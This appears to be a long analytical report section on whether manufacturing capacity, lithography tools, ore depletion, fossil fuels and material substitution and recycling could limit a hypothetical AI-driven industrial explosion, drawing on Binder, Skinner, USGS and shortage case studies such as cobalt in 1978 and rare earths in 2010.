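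Manufacturers also profit from scarcity. Because there are only three large manufacturers, each knows that adding a lot of capacity would lower the price of everything it sells. A manufacturer can also secure its own supply of parts without increasing the total supply. In October 2026 GE Vernova agreed to buy Trench Group, which makes bushings, the insulated fittings that carry a conductor through the wall of a transformer. The purchase will give GE Vernova more control over a scarce part, but it will not increase the world's supply of bushings unless Trench's factories also expand.

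The planned expansions are therefore weak evidence of how fast turbine production could grow if manufacturers were sure of their customers. In the war, the government removed the risk by paying for the factories itself. Government spending or financing from technology companies could do something similar for suppliers in an AI boom. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would at first raise the prices of physical goods and lead underused factories to produce more. Turbine prices have already risen, but production has so far been slow to respond.

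### Lithography tools

ASML doubled its annual sales of EUV tools, from 26 in 2019 to 53 in 2023, despite the pandemic. Sales then fell to 44 in 2024 and recovered to 48 in 2025. In 2022 the company planned to have the capacity to make 90 a year by 2025 or 2026. Some customers then postponed new fabs, so weak demand accounts for part of the gap between the plan and actual sales. ASML is planning a second campus in Eindhoven with room for 20,000 employees, the first of whom should move in around 2028.

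An EUV tool has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML buys most of them. The German company Zeiss is the only supplier of the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers. Zeiss needs months to polish and coat a mirror, and it has to build its own machines to measure the surface because nobody sells any that are accurate enough. ASML can't expand faster than these suppliers, and they face the same risk of adding capacity for a boom that ends.

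Chipmakers have roughly 300 EUV tools in use, so sales of 48 a year increase the number by about 16%. To increase it by 30%, ASML would have to sell about 90, which is the annual production capacity it planned in 2022. Sales would then have to rise by 30% every year to sustain that growth rate. The tools' total capacity grows somewhat faster than their number, because newer models process more wafers an hour.

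### Would chips be the slowest link?

People who expect an industrial explosion disagree about whether chip production would hold it back. Those who think it might point out that advanced chipmaking is very complex and has long lead times. A huge increase in spending might not double chip production every year, even if it could double steelmaking or construction. Chips might also become the bottleneck only after several doublings, once the economy had used up any spare capacity it started with.

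Memory chips are a recent example of such a shortage. Their manufacturers lost money in 2023 and cut investment. When demand from AI data centres surged in 2025, the manufacturers had too few factories, and prices rose severalfold by early 2026. Even at those prices, they could not raise output much until new factories were ready.

Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck in an economy already built for growth, because chips make up a small part of the equipment it needs and the chip industry could build extra capacity in advance. Many of the chips in robots and factory controls also don't need EUV tools, because older lithography tools can make them. ASML sells several hundred of these older tools a year, and Nikon and Canon sell them too.

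Whether there are enough tools to make the advanced chips that run AI depends mostly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. In a rough calculation, one EUV tool can make about a million exposures a year, and an advanced wafer needs around 20, so one tool is enough for about 50,000 wafers a year. At 40 working AI processors per wafer, that is 2 million processors, or 250,000 servers with eight each. On Binder's central assumption that a server replaces 130 workers, those servers could replace about 32 million people, before counting the tool time needed for memory chips. The 300 tools already in use would then be far more than enough.

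But the central assumption could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing per worker, one tool would supply the equivalent of about 300,000 workers a year. All 300 tools together would supply about 100 million, even if chipmakers used them only for AI chips. The world has more than 3.5 billion workers, so lithography would be a serious constraint for years. Binder agrees that far higher computing needs could slow growth substantially, but expects the slowdown to be temporary because the computing required for a given task has been falling quickly.

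Binder's point about building capacity in advance is correct as far as cost goes. Lithography tools make up only about 0.1% of world spending on new buildings and equipment. If these tools took five years to enter service and everything else took no time, growth would fall only from 0.8 to about 0.77 a year. The difficulty is that at that rate the economy would be about 46 times larger after five years, so ASML and its suppliers would have to start building about 46 times as many tools as the economy needed at the time. They would have to rely on a forecast, and in 2022 ASML's forecast for only three or four years ahead was almost twice what it went on to sell.

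## Ore grades, reserves and the evidence on depletion

More factories would shorten the queues for transformers and turbines but use more metal. Miners generally dig the richest and most accessible ore first, so an economy that doubled several times might have to rely on deposits that are poorer, deeper or harder to process. Geologists have estimated how much metal remains and how rich the ore is, while economists have looked for signs of scarcity in prices. Since the 1970s the two groups have often reached opposite conclusions.

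### Reserves as an inventory

World copper reserves in 2024 equalled 43 years of mine output. Reserves include only the copper that companies have found and measured and could mine profitably now, so this doesn't mean that copper will run out in the 2060s. USGS compares reserves to a working inventory. Proving that a deposit is worth mining is expensive, and a company with thirty years of ore has little reason to pay for more drilling.

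The table shows how copper reserves have changed, in millions of tonnes. The 1995 figures for reserves and output come from Philibert and Arndt's *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (2025), a study for the French Institute of International Relations.

| Year | Reserves | Mine output | Reserves in years of output | Mined since 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 280 | About 6 | About 47 | – |
| 1995 | 325 | 10.5 | 31 | About 200 |
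| 2024 | 980 | 23 | 43 | 712 |

By about 2002, companies had mined as much copper as the 1970 reserves contained. Over the whole period, they added about 1.4 billion tonnes to reserves, twice as much as they mined.

Some of the additions to reserves came from new deposits and some from drilling around existing mines. Better methods and higher prices also made lower-grade rock profitable to mine. Philibert and Arndt report that the inflation-adjusted copper price has roughly doubled since the 1990s, so the tripling of reserves since 1995 is partly due to the higher price.

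Reserve figures are also less precise than they look. USGS compiles them from governments, company reports and trade articles, and sometimes repeats an old figure for years. It lists 100 million tonnes of copper reserves for Australia, but Flanagan notes that only 27 million meet the country's code for company reporting or an equivalent standard.

Estimates of resources are larger and less certain than estimates of reserves. USGS estimated that, as of 2015, identified deposits still held 1.5 billion tonnes of copper and undiscovered deposits held 3.5 billion. In 1970 the estimate for both together was 1.6 billion. The newer figures cover only the top kilometre of the crust for the most important type of deposit, and the top 2.5 kilometres for another.

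### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* used reserves more carefully than many later critics acknowledged. It calculated that known copper reserves would last 36 years at the rate of use at the time, 21 years if use grew by 4.6% a year, and 48 years if use grew at that rate but reserves were five times larger. In the last case, copper would have run out around 2020. This proved wrong partly because copper mining grew by only about 2.5% a year. Reserves also grew more than the book allowed for. The copper mined since 1970 and the reserves left in 2024 together come to six times the 1970 reserves.

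The book's main argument came from a computer model of the world economy. In its standard scenario, industry needs more and more capital to obtain resources as they become scarcer. Eventually too little capital is left to replace worn-out factories, and industrial output falls sharply in the first half of the twenty-first century.

In 2008 the physicist Graham Turner compared the scenarios with data up to 2000 and found that the standard scenario fitted closely. In 2021 the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington found that newer data fitted two other scenarios better: one with twice the resources, in which output collapses mainly because of pollution, and one with rapid technological progress, in which output declines more gently. These comparisons are weak evidence about depletion, because the scenarios differ little before about 2020 and all describe a growing economy until then.

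### Falling grades

The best evidence for depletion is that ore has become poorer. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages a little over 0.5% today. *The Nature and Use of Copper Reserve and Resource Data* (Cox, Wright and Coakley, 1981) found that companies had developed many more American deposits per decade since 1960 without a matching increase in copper, partly because the new finds were smaller or poorer.

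A mine must process 1 / (grade × recovery) tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper, where recovery is the share of the copper that the concentrator captures. The table assumes 85% recovery and 2.5 tonnes of waste rock for every tonne of ore, which is typical of the open-pit mine described in Skinner's *Earth resources* (1979).

| Copper in the ore | Ore milled per tonne of copper | Total rock moved per tonne of copper |
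|---|---|---|
| 1% | 118 tonnes | 412 tonnes |
| 0.5% | 235 tonnes | 824 tonnes |
| 0.25% | 471 tonnes | 1,647 tonnes |
| 0.1% | 1,176 tonnes | 4,118 tonnes |

When the grade falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, a mine has to move and grind twice as much rock for the same copper. If it also has to double its output, it needs four times as many trucks and mills. Poor ores often contain smaller mineral grains, so they need finer grinding.

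Smelting takes the same energy per tonne of copper whatever the ore's grade, because the concentrate has about the same copper content. On Skinner's figures, halving the grade from 0.5% to 0.25% therefore raises the total energy per tonne of copper by about 70%, rather than 100%.

### Skinner's barrier

Brian Skinner, a geologist at Yale, first argued in *Second iron age ahead* (1976) that costs would jump once the ordinary ores were gone.

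In ore, copper forms grains of its own minerals, which a concentrator can separate from the waste. But copper forms such minerals only where an unusual process, often hot water moving through cracks, has concentrated it to about 0.1% or more. In ordinary rock, copper atoms are scattered inside common minerals such as mica, where they replace other atoms. There are no grains of copper minerals to separate, so a plant would have to break down the common minerals chemically to extract the copper.

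Nobody extracts copper this way, so Skinner estimated the energy needed from studies of making aluminium from clay. The figures below are the results converted to gigajoules (GJ) per tonne of copper.

| Source | Copper content | Energy per tonne | Compared with 0.7% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfide ore | 0.7% | 123 GJ | 1× |
| Sulfide ore | 0.1% | 584 GJ | 5× |
| Ordinary rock | 0.1% | 5,700 GJ | 46× |
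| Ordinary rock | 0.01% | 56,000 GJ | 457× |

Extracting copper from ordinary rock takes about ten times as much energy as extracting it from sulfide ore of the same grade. The actual increase would be larger, because large bodies of ordinary rock contain less than 0.1% copper. Going from the poorest sulfide ore to rock with 0.01% copper would multiply the energy by almost a hundred. The highest figure from Skinner's calculation is therefore close to the low end of Binder's range of 100 to 1,000 times. Producing today's copper output from rock with 0.01% copper would take about twice the world's current total energy use.

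Skinner thought that past success with poorer ores was a bad guide to the future, since technology had never been tested by a real global shortage of a metal. The argument doesn't apply to iron or aluminium, which are so common that they form minerals of their own in many ordinary rocks.

The amount of copper in ore minerals, where it is cheaper to extract, is uncertain. Skinner estimated that between 0.001% and 0.01% of a scarce metal in the crust occurs in ore minerals. According to *Can ultimate recoverable resources (URRs) be assessed?* (2023), a United Nations panel took 0.01% of the metal in the top kilometre of the continents as a reasonable upper limit on what people could extract. For copper, that is roughly one to two billion tonnes. This limit is probably too low, because miners have already extracted about 0.8 billion tonnes and reserves contain almost another billion.

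### Prices and technology

Economists have mostly judged scarcity by prices. In 1931 Harold Hotelling considered a mine owner who can sell a tonne of metal now and earn interest on the profit, or leave it in the ground. Owners will be willing to wait only if the profit per tonne is rising at the rate of interest, so

p − c = (p₀ − c₀) e^(rt)

where p is the price, c is the cost of extraction, r is the interest rate, t is time, and p₀ and c₀ are the starting values. At 4% interest after inflation, the profit on a tonne would rise about fiftyfold in a century.

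Copper prices have not followed this pattern. The inflation-adjusted American price fell by roughly three-quarters between 1900 and 2000, even though the ore became much poorer. New deposits and cheaper mining kept pushing the price down. The poor fit between copper prices and the pattern also suggests that mine owners have not expected copper to run out soon, though few of them plan a century ahead.

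In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that any raw materials Ehrlich chose would become cheaper after inflation. Ehrlich and colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, to be priced again after ten years. World population grew by more than 800 million in that time, but the real price of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, the fall in the value of the $1,000 basket (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026, *Photons = Tokens*).

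Simon was lucky that the bet began after the commodity boom of the 1970s. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski tested ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Copper often traded above $13,000 a tonne in early 2026, according to FNArena (2026), an investment news site. That is about 50% more than in 1980, after adjusting for inflation.

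Longer price records don't settle whether minerals are running out either. The economic historian David Jacks, in *From Boom to Bust* (2013), found that the real prices of fuels and minerals have tended to rise modestly since 1950, with decades-long booms and slumps around that trend. A rising price could mean that ore is getting worse, or only that demand has grown faster than companies can open mines. The copper price rose after 2003 mainly because Chinese demand surged and new mines were slow to follow, so the rise is poor evidence of how much copper is left.

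Energy use is a more direct measure of whether technology has kept up with falling grades. Philibert and Arndt give these figures, from research by Nadine Rötzer and Mario Schmidt:

| Year | Average copper in ore | Energy per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 1.7% | 70 GJ |
| 1970 | 1.3% | 53 GJ |
| 2010 | 0.7% | 69 GJ |

Philibert and Arndt point out that producing a tonne of copper took almost the same energy in 2010 as in 1930, although the ore contained less than half as much copper. But energy per tonne fell only until 1970, largely because of the shift to open-pit mining, and then rose by 30%. Skinner's figures imply that the fall in grade after 1970 would have raised it by about 40% with no change in technology, so technology offset only about a quarter of the effect in that period.

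*Decreasing Ore Grades in Global Metallic Mining* (Calvo, Mudd and colleagues, 2016) covers more recent years and gives a somewhat better result. It uses company reports for 38 mines, 14 of them in Chile. At the copper mines, the average grade fell by about 25% in ten years. Total energy use rose by 46%, but output rose by about 30%, so energy per tonne of copper rose by only about 12%. Binder cites the 46% without mentioning the increase in output, which makes the effect of poorer ore look larger than it was.

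Ore grades can fall even when rich ore is not running out. Larger trucks and mills make poor ore profitable, and companies may choose a huge low-grade deposit over a small rich one. Northey, Mohr and colleagues suggest in *Modelling future copper ore grade decline* (2014) that grades may fall more slowly in future. According to Binder's summary of their work, mined ore is already close to the average grade of known resources, about 0.49%. Philibert and Arndt expect an average of 0.53% in 2050. They assume that copper demand will roughly double by then, but in an economy growing at 30% a year, demand could double in less than three years.

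### What a larger economy would need

Binder's appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more equipment mining would need for each tonne of output as the economy grew. The estimates assume no new technology, no substitution and no mining of the sea floor.

| Resource | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Aluminium | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
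| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Natural gas | 1.3× | About 2× | 3–4× |
| Coal | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Oil | About 2× | Not possible | Not possible |

For iron, the figures are low because the poorest ore that companies mine contains almost half as much iron as the richest. The world has more than 800 billion tonnes of iron ore resources and mines 2.5 billion tonnes a year. Even if mining grew by 30% a year, the ore would last about 17 years, by which time annual output would be more than 80 times today's. *Resource depletion scenarios* describes a model in which iron ore output might level off and stay flat until 2100. The model combines known resources with estimates of future demand, so the plateau need not mean that ore runs short.

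Aluminium has a similar margin. Its usual ore, bauxite, would last about 64 years at today's rate, but clay and other common rocks contain a great deal of aluminium too. Making the metal takes so much electricity that power is likely to limit production more than ore.

The copper estimates are less secure. Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the economy means mining about 800 million more. Binder then takes the grade of the next ore mined from curves Michael Gerst published in 2008. The grade falls to 0.37% if the economy doubles, 0.25% if it grows to five times its size and 0.15% if it grows to ten times.

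Gerst's curves cover only about 1.8 billion tonnes of copper. By Binder's method, an economy five times as large would need 3.2 billion tonnes of new copper, which is more than the curves cover. An economy ten times as large would need 7.2 billion tonnes. The USGS estimate, which includes undiscovered deposits, leaves only about 4.8 billion tonnes after subtracting what miners have extracted since 2015.

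The tenfold case therefore looks impossible with today's use of copper, not just 3.3 times as expensive. Binder puts total extraction in that case at more than 5 billion tonnes, although the method implies 8 billion, and warns that the estimate probably breaks down there. The copper industry usually says that about two-thirds of the copper ever mined is still in use. On that assumption, an economy ten times as large would need about 4.8 billion tonnes of new copper, or nearly all that USGS estimates is left. Deeper mining could add to the supply, and aluminium could replace much of the copper.

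Nickel is the worst of the four metals in the table. Binder cites a study of nine metals in which Michael Priester and colleagues found that the richest tenth of nickel resources holds only 1.7% of the nickel. The figure for iron and zinc is 15–20%. There is therefore little rich nickel ore to use first.

### Oil, gas and coal

Unlike copper, which stays in use for decades, most oil is burned within months. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Roughly a third of the oil used so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into making the materials for the capital that exists today and running the equipment that built it.

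Doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, including oil used for other purposes during the expansion. An economy five times as large would need at least 2,500 billion. Oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated, might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels, but at a very high cost. Binder concludes that oil would run short before any other major resource.

The one-third share is a rough inference from how much of GDP goes to investment. Oil mostly fuels transport, while steelworks and cement kilns burn mainly coal, so the true share may be lower. Companies in South Africa and China make liquid fuel from coal, and electric vehicles don't need liquid fuel. An oil shortage is therefore more likely to force a change of technology than to cap growth.

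The rate of oil extraction could limit growth before the total amount in the ground does. If today's capital stock took 500 billion barrels of oil to build, adding 30% to it in a year by the same methods would take 150 billion barrels, while the world now produces about 37 billion a year.

Gas and coal would last longer. People have used only about 16% of the recoverable gas, and supplies would become tight only when the economy was eight to ten times as large. They have mined about 400 billion tonnes of coal, out of more than 10,000 billion that may be recoverable, but the remaining coal is increasingly deep. Chinese coal mines average 600 metres deep and are getting about 15 metres deeper each year.

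### By-product metals

Some metals are available only as by-products of mining others. Morocco has the world's only true cobalt mine, according to Philibert and Arndt, and the rest of the supply comes from copper and nickel mines. Most of the world's selenium and tellurium comes from copper mines, and 71% of silver comes from mines for zinc, lead, copper or gold.

A higher cobalt price does little to increase supply, because most cobalt comes from copper and nickel mines and is too small a part of their income to justify digging more ore. If every industry grew together, cobalt output would rise along with copper and nickel. A shortage would appear if cobalt demand grew faster than demand for the other two, or if users replaced copper with aluminium and copper mines closed. Many batteries already contain no cobalt, which makes a shortage less of a threat.

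Dysprosium helps magnets keep their strength in hot motors. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, a group of similar metals, in proportions that miners can't change. To get a tonne of dysprosium, they may have to extract 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths, most of which they might be unable to sell. Binder estimates that the equipment needed per tonne would rise sevenfold in an economy ten times as large. That would make dysprosium far more expensive, but it would still be available, because total rare earth reserves would last more than 230 years at today's rate.

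### Deep-sea mining

Lumps of metal-rich rock called nodules lie on the floor of the Pacific, 4 to 6 kilometres down. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives estimates for the best-known area, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. Its nodules contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land, and 50 million tonnes of cobalt, more than four times those on land. They also contain 230 million tonnes of copper, equal to ten years of world mine output.

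A vehicle would suck up the nodules and pump them to a ship, with no blasting or digging. Processing would be harder, because the copper is scattered through manganese minerals and doesn't form grains of its own. Skinner expected nodules to need about as much energy as ordinary rock of the same grade. On that estimate, nodules averaging 1.1% copper would need roughly as much energy as a 0.1% sulfide ore, though the same processing would also yield nickel, cobalt and manganese.

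No company had mined the deep sea commercially by 2025. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates the sea floor outside national waters, had not agreed on rules for mining it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered American officials to speed up permits under US law instead, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one within days. Many governments and scientists want a moratorium because little is known about life on the sea floor and how long it would take to recover from mining.

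### From tonnes in the ground to tonnes a year

A geological survey gives the tonnage and grade of a deposit, which engineers can use to estimate the cost of mining it. How fast the metal comes out depends on the size of the mine. Companies build larger mines on larger deposits, but a deposit twice as large typically gets a mine less than twice as large, so it takes longer to exhaust.

Northey, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating an upper limit for primary copper supply*, used this pattern to calculate how much copper the world could mine each year if every known deposit were in production at once. The 407 deposits with reserves in 2015 could supply 22 to 27 million tonnes a year, about the same as present output. All 2,296 deposits with estimated resources could supply 59 to 69 million tonnes a year.

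If copper mining grew by 30% a year, annual output would pass 69 million tonnes in a little over four years. The same deposits hold just over 3 billion tonnes, enough for more than thirteen years of that growth. Demand might also jump at the start. Increasing the copper now in use by 30% in a single year would take 160 to 240 million tonnes, depending on how much of the copper ever mined is still in use. An economy that built factories instead of houses would need less.

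The upper limit reflects the size of mine that companies have chosen to build at ordinary prices and interest rates. At 59 to 69 million tonnes a year, the known deposits would last almost fifty years on average. If companies built mines large enough to empty the deposits in twelve years, output could reach about 250 million tonnes a year, but each deposit would need about four times as many trucks and mills. That would be easier in an open pit than in a deep mine, where all the ore has to come up through a few shafts.

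## Evidence on substitution, recycling and using less material

A fast-growing economy will have to get by with less newly mined metal if mines can't keep pace with demand. Users can switch to another material, recover metal from old goods, or put less metal into each product. The best evidence on switching comes from sudden shortages, when users had to pay several times the usual price.

### Cobalt after 1978

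In May 1978 about 5,000 rebels invaded the Shaba province of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo), which then mined about half the world's cobalt. They stayed for two weeks, and the mines lost power for five days. Alonso, Field and colleagues point out in *Material Availability and the Supply Chain* that Zaire still produced more cobalt in 1978 than its average for the previous three years. But demand was already rising, and customers panicked and hoarded the metal. Barbera (1982) reports in *Cobalt*, a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, that the price rose from about $12,000 a tonne in 1977 to $55,000 in 1979. Some buyers paid twice that. The episode therefore tested how buyers respond to high prices more than how they respond to a physical shortage.

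Mines could add little supply because most cobalt is a by-product of mining other metals. The table shows how American users responded, according to Barbera. The cut in use is how far actual use fell below what each industry would have needed at its earlier rate of use. The last two columns give price elasticities, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%.

| Use | Share of cobalt use | Cut in use, 1976–80 | Short-run elasticity | Long-run elasticity |
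|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines and gas turbines | 25% | 10% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Magnets | 23% | 22% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Machinery and cutting tools | 17% | 24% | – | 0.27 |
| Paints | 15% | 15% | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Catalysts | 10% | 6% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Ceramics | 8% | 38% | – | 0.37 |
| All uses | 100% | 19% | – | 0.32 |

By 1980 nearly all car radios had ceramic magnets, which contain no cobalt. These magnets usually have to be larger, but that matters little in a loudspeaker. Toolmakers reduced the cobalt in their hardest cutting tools from about 10% to 7%. Recycled scrap rose from 2.4% of American cobalt consumption to 6.9%.

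Jet engine makers had fewer options. Cobalt helps hot engine parts keep their strength, and any new alloy needs long testing. Even existing cobalt-free alloys did not fully enter production until 1981. Engine makers could afford to keep buying cobalt in the meantime, because even at four times the 1979 price it would have made up less than 3% of an engine's price. They outbid other users, and cobalt use in transport rose by about two-thirds between 1975–77 and 1979–81, based on Alonso and colleagues' figures.

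The shortage also encouraged research into magnets without cobalt. Devine, writing on a magnet supplier's blog (*costly cobalt*), says this research led to the neodymium magnets now common in electric motors. Those magnets contain rare earths, so manufacturers came to depend on another concentrated supply instead.

Cobalt later became important in lithium-ion batteries, and its price nearly tripled between early 2017 and spring 2018. Many carmakers have since adopted lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt or nickel. These supplied almost half of the battery capacity in new electric cars in 2024, up from less than a fifth in 2020, according to the IEA. They store roughly a fifth to a third less energy per kilogram, but they cost less and last longer. Researchers had developed the chemistry in the 1990s, so companies only had to improve it and build factories. The switch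 continued after cobalt became cheap again, which suggests the cobalt price was only part of the reason.

### Rare earths in 2010 and 2025

In 2010 China produced almost all the world's rare earths. It cut its export quota by 40%, to about 30,000 tonnes a year, and briefly stopped exports to Japan during a territorial dispute, as Klimek (2025) recounts. The price of neodymium rose about tenfold and then fell most of the way back, although China kept the restrictions.

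Sprecher, Daigo and colleagues (2017), in *Novel Indicators for the Quantification of Resilience in Critical Material Supply Chains*, used 220 recorded events and interviews with 16 experts to reconstruct how the neodymium magnet supply chain responded to a disruption. They estimate that substitution reduced demand for the magnets by about 10% of the market a year, while new production outside China added about 4% a year. These and other responses let the supply chain recover in two years. They regard these figures as correct only to an order of magnitude.

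How long users needed to change a component depended mostly on testing. Makers of consumer products could do it within months if the change needed no new research. Carmakers took about a year, and aerospace and defence companies took up to five years. After two years, some makers of audio and factory equipment had almost completely stopped using rare-earth magnets. Others bought weaker grades, or magnets made of samarium and cobalt, whose price then rose by about 10%.

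Within three years, magnet makers also learned to use up to 50% less dysprosium by placing it only along the boundaries between the magnet's crystals, where it is most effective. They had finished the basic research, which took two or three years, before the crisis. The method did not reduce total rare earth use, because the magnets then needed more neodymium. One patent described a magnet that avoided dysprosium by being twice as large.

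Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* (2025) calls the shortage "the rare-earth crisis that never was". That fairly describes its effect on the world economy, but it caused large losses for some traders, whose customers had made them stockpile at the highest prices. The shortage also did little to reduce dependence on China, which still refined more than 91% of the world's rare earths in 2024.

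China restricted exports again in April 2025 by requiring licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that these rules are still in force, and that China has suspended a broader set, dating from October 2025, until 10 January 2027. In July 2026 China barred exports of goods with military uses to 14 European organizations, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026).

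Prices outside China show how little other refineries can supply. On 17 November 2026, high-purity yttrium oxide, which protects jet engine parts from heat, cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and $9 in China. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) quotes the analysts Paul Wong and Jacob White, who say that high prices can't fix the shortage quickly because buyers need refineries and magnet factories as well as mines.

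Carmakers were better prepared than in 2010. The latest Nissan Leaf contains about 90% less of the heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, than the first model did, according to Sina Auto's *日本车企正积极构建“无稀土”供应链！* (2026). This took about fifteen years. The Japanese supplier Astemo has developed a motor that uses iron-based magnets instead of neodymium and aims to have it in cars around 2030. Honda has invested in Niron, an American company that makes magnets without rare earths, as Leggett reports in *Honda invests in US-based rare-earth-free magnet company* (2026).

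Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in September 2026 that the Cybercab's motor uses no rare earths and does not reduce the car's range. An industry expert in *Elon Musk says Tesla has a rare-earth-free motor. Should China be worried?* (2026) doubted that it would match the efficiency of ordinary motors. Ceramic magnets, the usual alternative, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy per unit of volume as neodymium magnets. Designers can partly compensate with a larger motor, which is easier to fit in a factory than in a robot's arm.

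### Aluminium for copper

Copper matters more than cobalt or rare earths to an economy that is building factories and power lines, and its main substitute, aluminium, is well understood. An aluminium wire has 61% of the conductivity of a copper wire with the same cross-section. To carry the same current with the same losses, it needs 1.64 times the area (1/0.61), which makes it about 28% thicker. Aluminium is 30% as dense as copper, so the thicker wire weighs about half as much (1.64 × 0.30). At recent prices, the metal in it costs less than a fifth as much.

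Most overhead power lines already use aluminium instead of copper. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large for the same output, which is acceptable in most factories. Reliable connections are harder to make with aluminium, because it forms an insulating oxide layer and slowly deforms under pressure. When copper was expensive in the 1960s and early 1970s, American builders wired many houses with aluminium. Some connections loosened, overheated and started fires, and builders mostly went back to copper. Better alloys and fittings have since reduced the problem.

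Replacing all the copper mined in 2025 would take about 11 million tonnes of aluminium, equal to 15% of what the world now makes. Smelting that aluminium would use about 170 terawatt-hours, or roughly half a percent of the world's electricity. A complete switch would be impractical because of uses such as the fine wiring in many chips, but these need much less metal than power cables do.

### Substitutes for 62 metals

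Engineers may remember successful substitutions better than failed ones. In *On the materials basis of modern society*, Graedel, Harper and colleagues avoided this bias by looking for substitutes for 62 metals in all their major uses. They asked specialists how well the best substitute performed in each use and rated it exemplary, good, adequate or poor. They rated boron nitride an adequate substitute for tungsten in cutting and mining tools, which use half the tungsten supply, and molybdenum a good substitute in lamps and special steels.

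None of the 62 metals studied had an exemplary substitute in every major use. For a dozen, substitutes for the major uses were inadequate or did not seem to exist. Copper, manganese, chromium and lead also had poor substitutes, while aluminium and zinc had better ones.

These ratings are compatible with aluminium's success in power lines because they measure how well a substitute performs in existing uses, combined across all of a metal's uses. A larger motor or a thicker cable therefore counts against aluminium even if the buyer has plenty of room. The study also mostly covered replacing one material with another, whereas after 2010 some companies redesigned the whole product, for example by building wind turbines with gears and no permanent magnets. Sprecher and colleagues note that an earlier assessment based on expert opinion had called most substitution away from rare earths difficult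 or impossible. Even so, their interviewees expected substitution to reach only 20–50% of demand for neodymium magnets.

### Elasticities and many shortages at once

Barbera's price elasticities for cobalt are a rough guide to how easily other inputs replace a single metal. The price elasticity almost equals the elasticity of substitution when the metal is a tiny part of a product's cost, because a higher metal price then hardly affects how many products people buy. By this measure, the elasticity of substitution for cobalt was around 0.1 or less in engines and magnets after a year, and about 0.3 across all uses after several years. The estimates for engines were not statistically significant. Eden and Kuruc's estimate of close to 1 for all natural resources covers half a century, which gave people time to invent new methods and buy different goods.

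If a metal starts with a tiny share of the economy, output can grow many times over before a fixed supply of that metal caps it. Cobalt accounted for about 0.007% of American output at 1982 prices. If its supply never grew, the formula for a fixed input would cap output at about 90 times its starting level with an elasticity of substitution of 0.32, and at about three times with an elasticity of 0.1. An economy growing at 30% a year would triple in about four years, while Barbera's estimate of the long-run response in jet engines covers six years. Slow substitution could therefore delay growth even where enough substitution was eventually possible.

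The cap would be lower if many materials ran short at the same time. If the supply of all mined materials, which make up about 1% of output, stayed fixed and the elasticity were still 0.32, output could grow only about ninefold. The elasticity would probably be lower too, because the usual substitute for one metal is another metal. *Solutions of Critical Raw Materials Issues Regarding Iron-Based Alloys* gives the example of tungsten and vanadium in tool steel, which niobium or titanium could replace, but both of those are also on the list of critical materials.

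In all these shortages, users could switch to other materials that were still cheap, as the United States did when it made wartime rubber from surplus grain. Iron and aluminium ores are plentiful enough to serve as substitutes in a much larger economy, but factories would have to produce the metals fast enough. The shortages were also mild compared with what explosive growth could cause. Zaire's output never fell for a whole year, and Sprecher and colleagues put the loss of rare earths at about 20,000 tonnes, less than a sixth of world production.

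### How growth limits recycling

Recycling can supply most of a material when demand is steady, but much less when demand is growing fast. Suppose every product lasts L years, demand grows at a rate g, and recyclers recover all the metal. This year's scrap then contains the metal that went into products L years ago, when demand was smaller by a factor of (1 + g)^L. Old scrap can therefore meet at most

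1 / (1 + g)^L

of today's demand.

| Product life | 3% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 86% | 62% | 27% |
| 15 years | 64% | 24% | 2% |
| 30 years | 41% | 6% | 0.04% |

In China, for example, more than ten times as much nickel went into use in 2005 as came out of use, according to Graedel and colleagues, and most of the scrap came from factories rather than old products. Demand growth of a little over 12% a year would produce the same ratio if products lasted 20 years. Recycling can meet a larger share of demand as growth slows. *Mapping anthropogenic mineral generation in China* projects that the need for new iron, lead and zinc in Chinese vehicles and appliances will level off as the number in use approaches its maximum.

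The figures for 30% growth assume the boom has lasted longer than the life of the products. At the start, scrap would still come from products made during decades of slower growth. If products last 30 years and demand had been growing by 3% a year, old scrap could meet 41% of demand at the beginning of the boom, 13% after five years and 4% after ten. Owners could also scrap cars and other consumer goods early, but only once.

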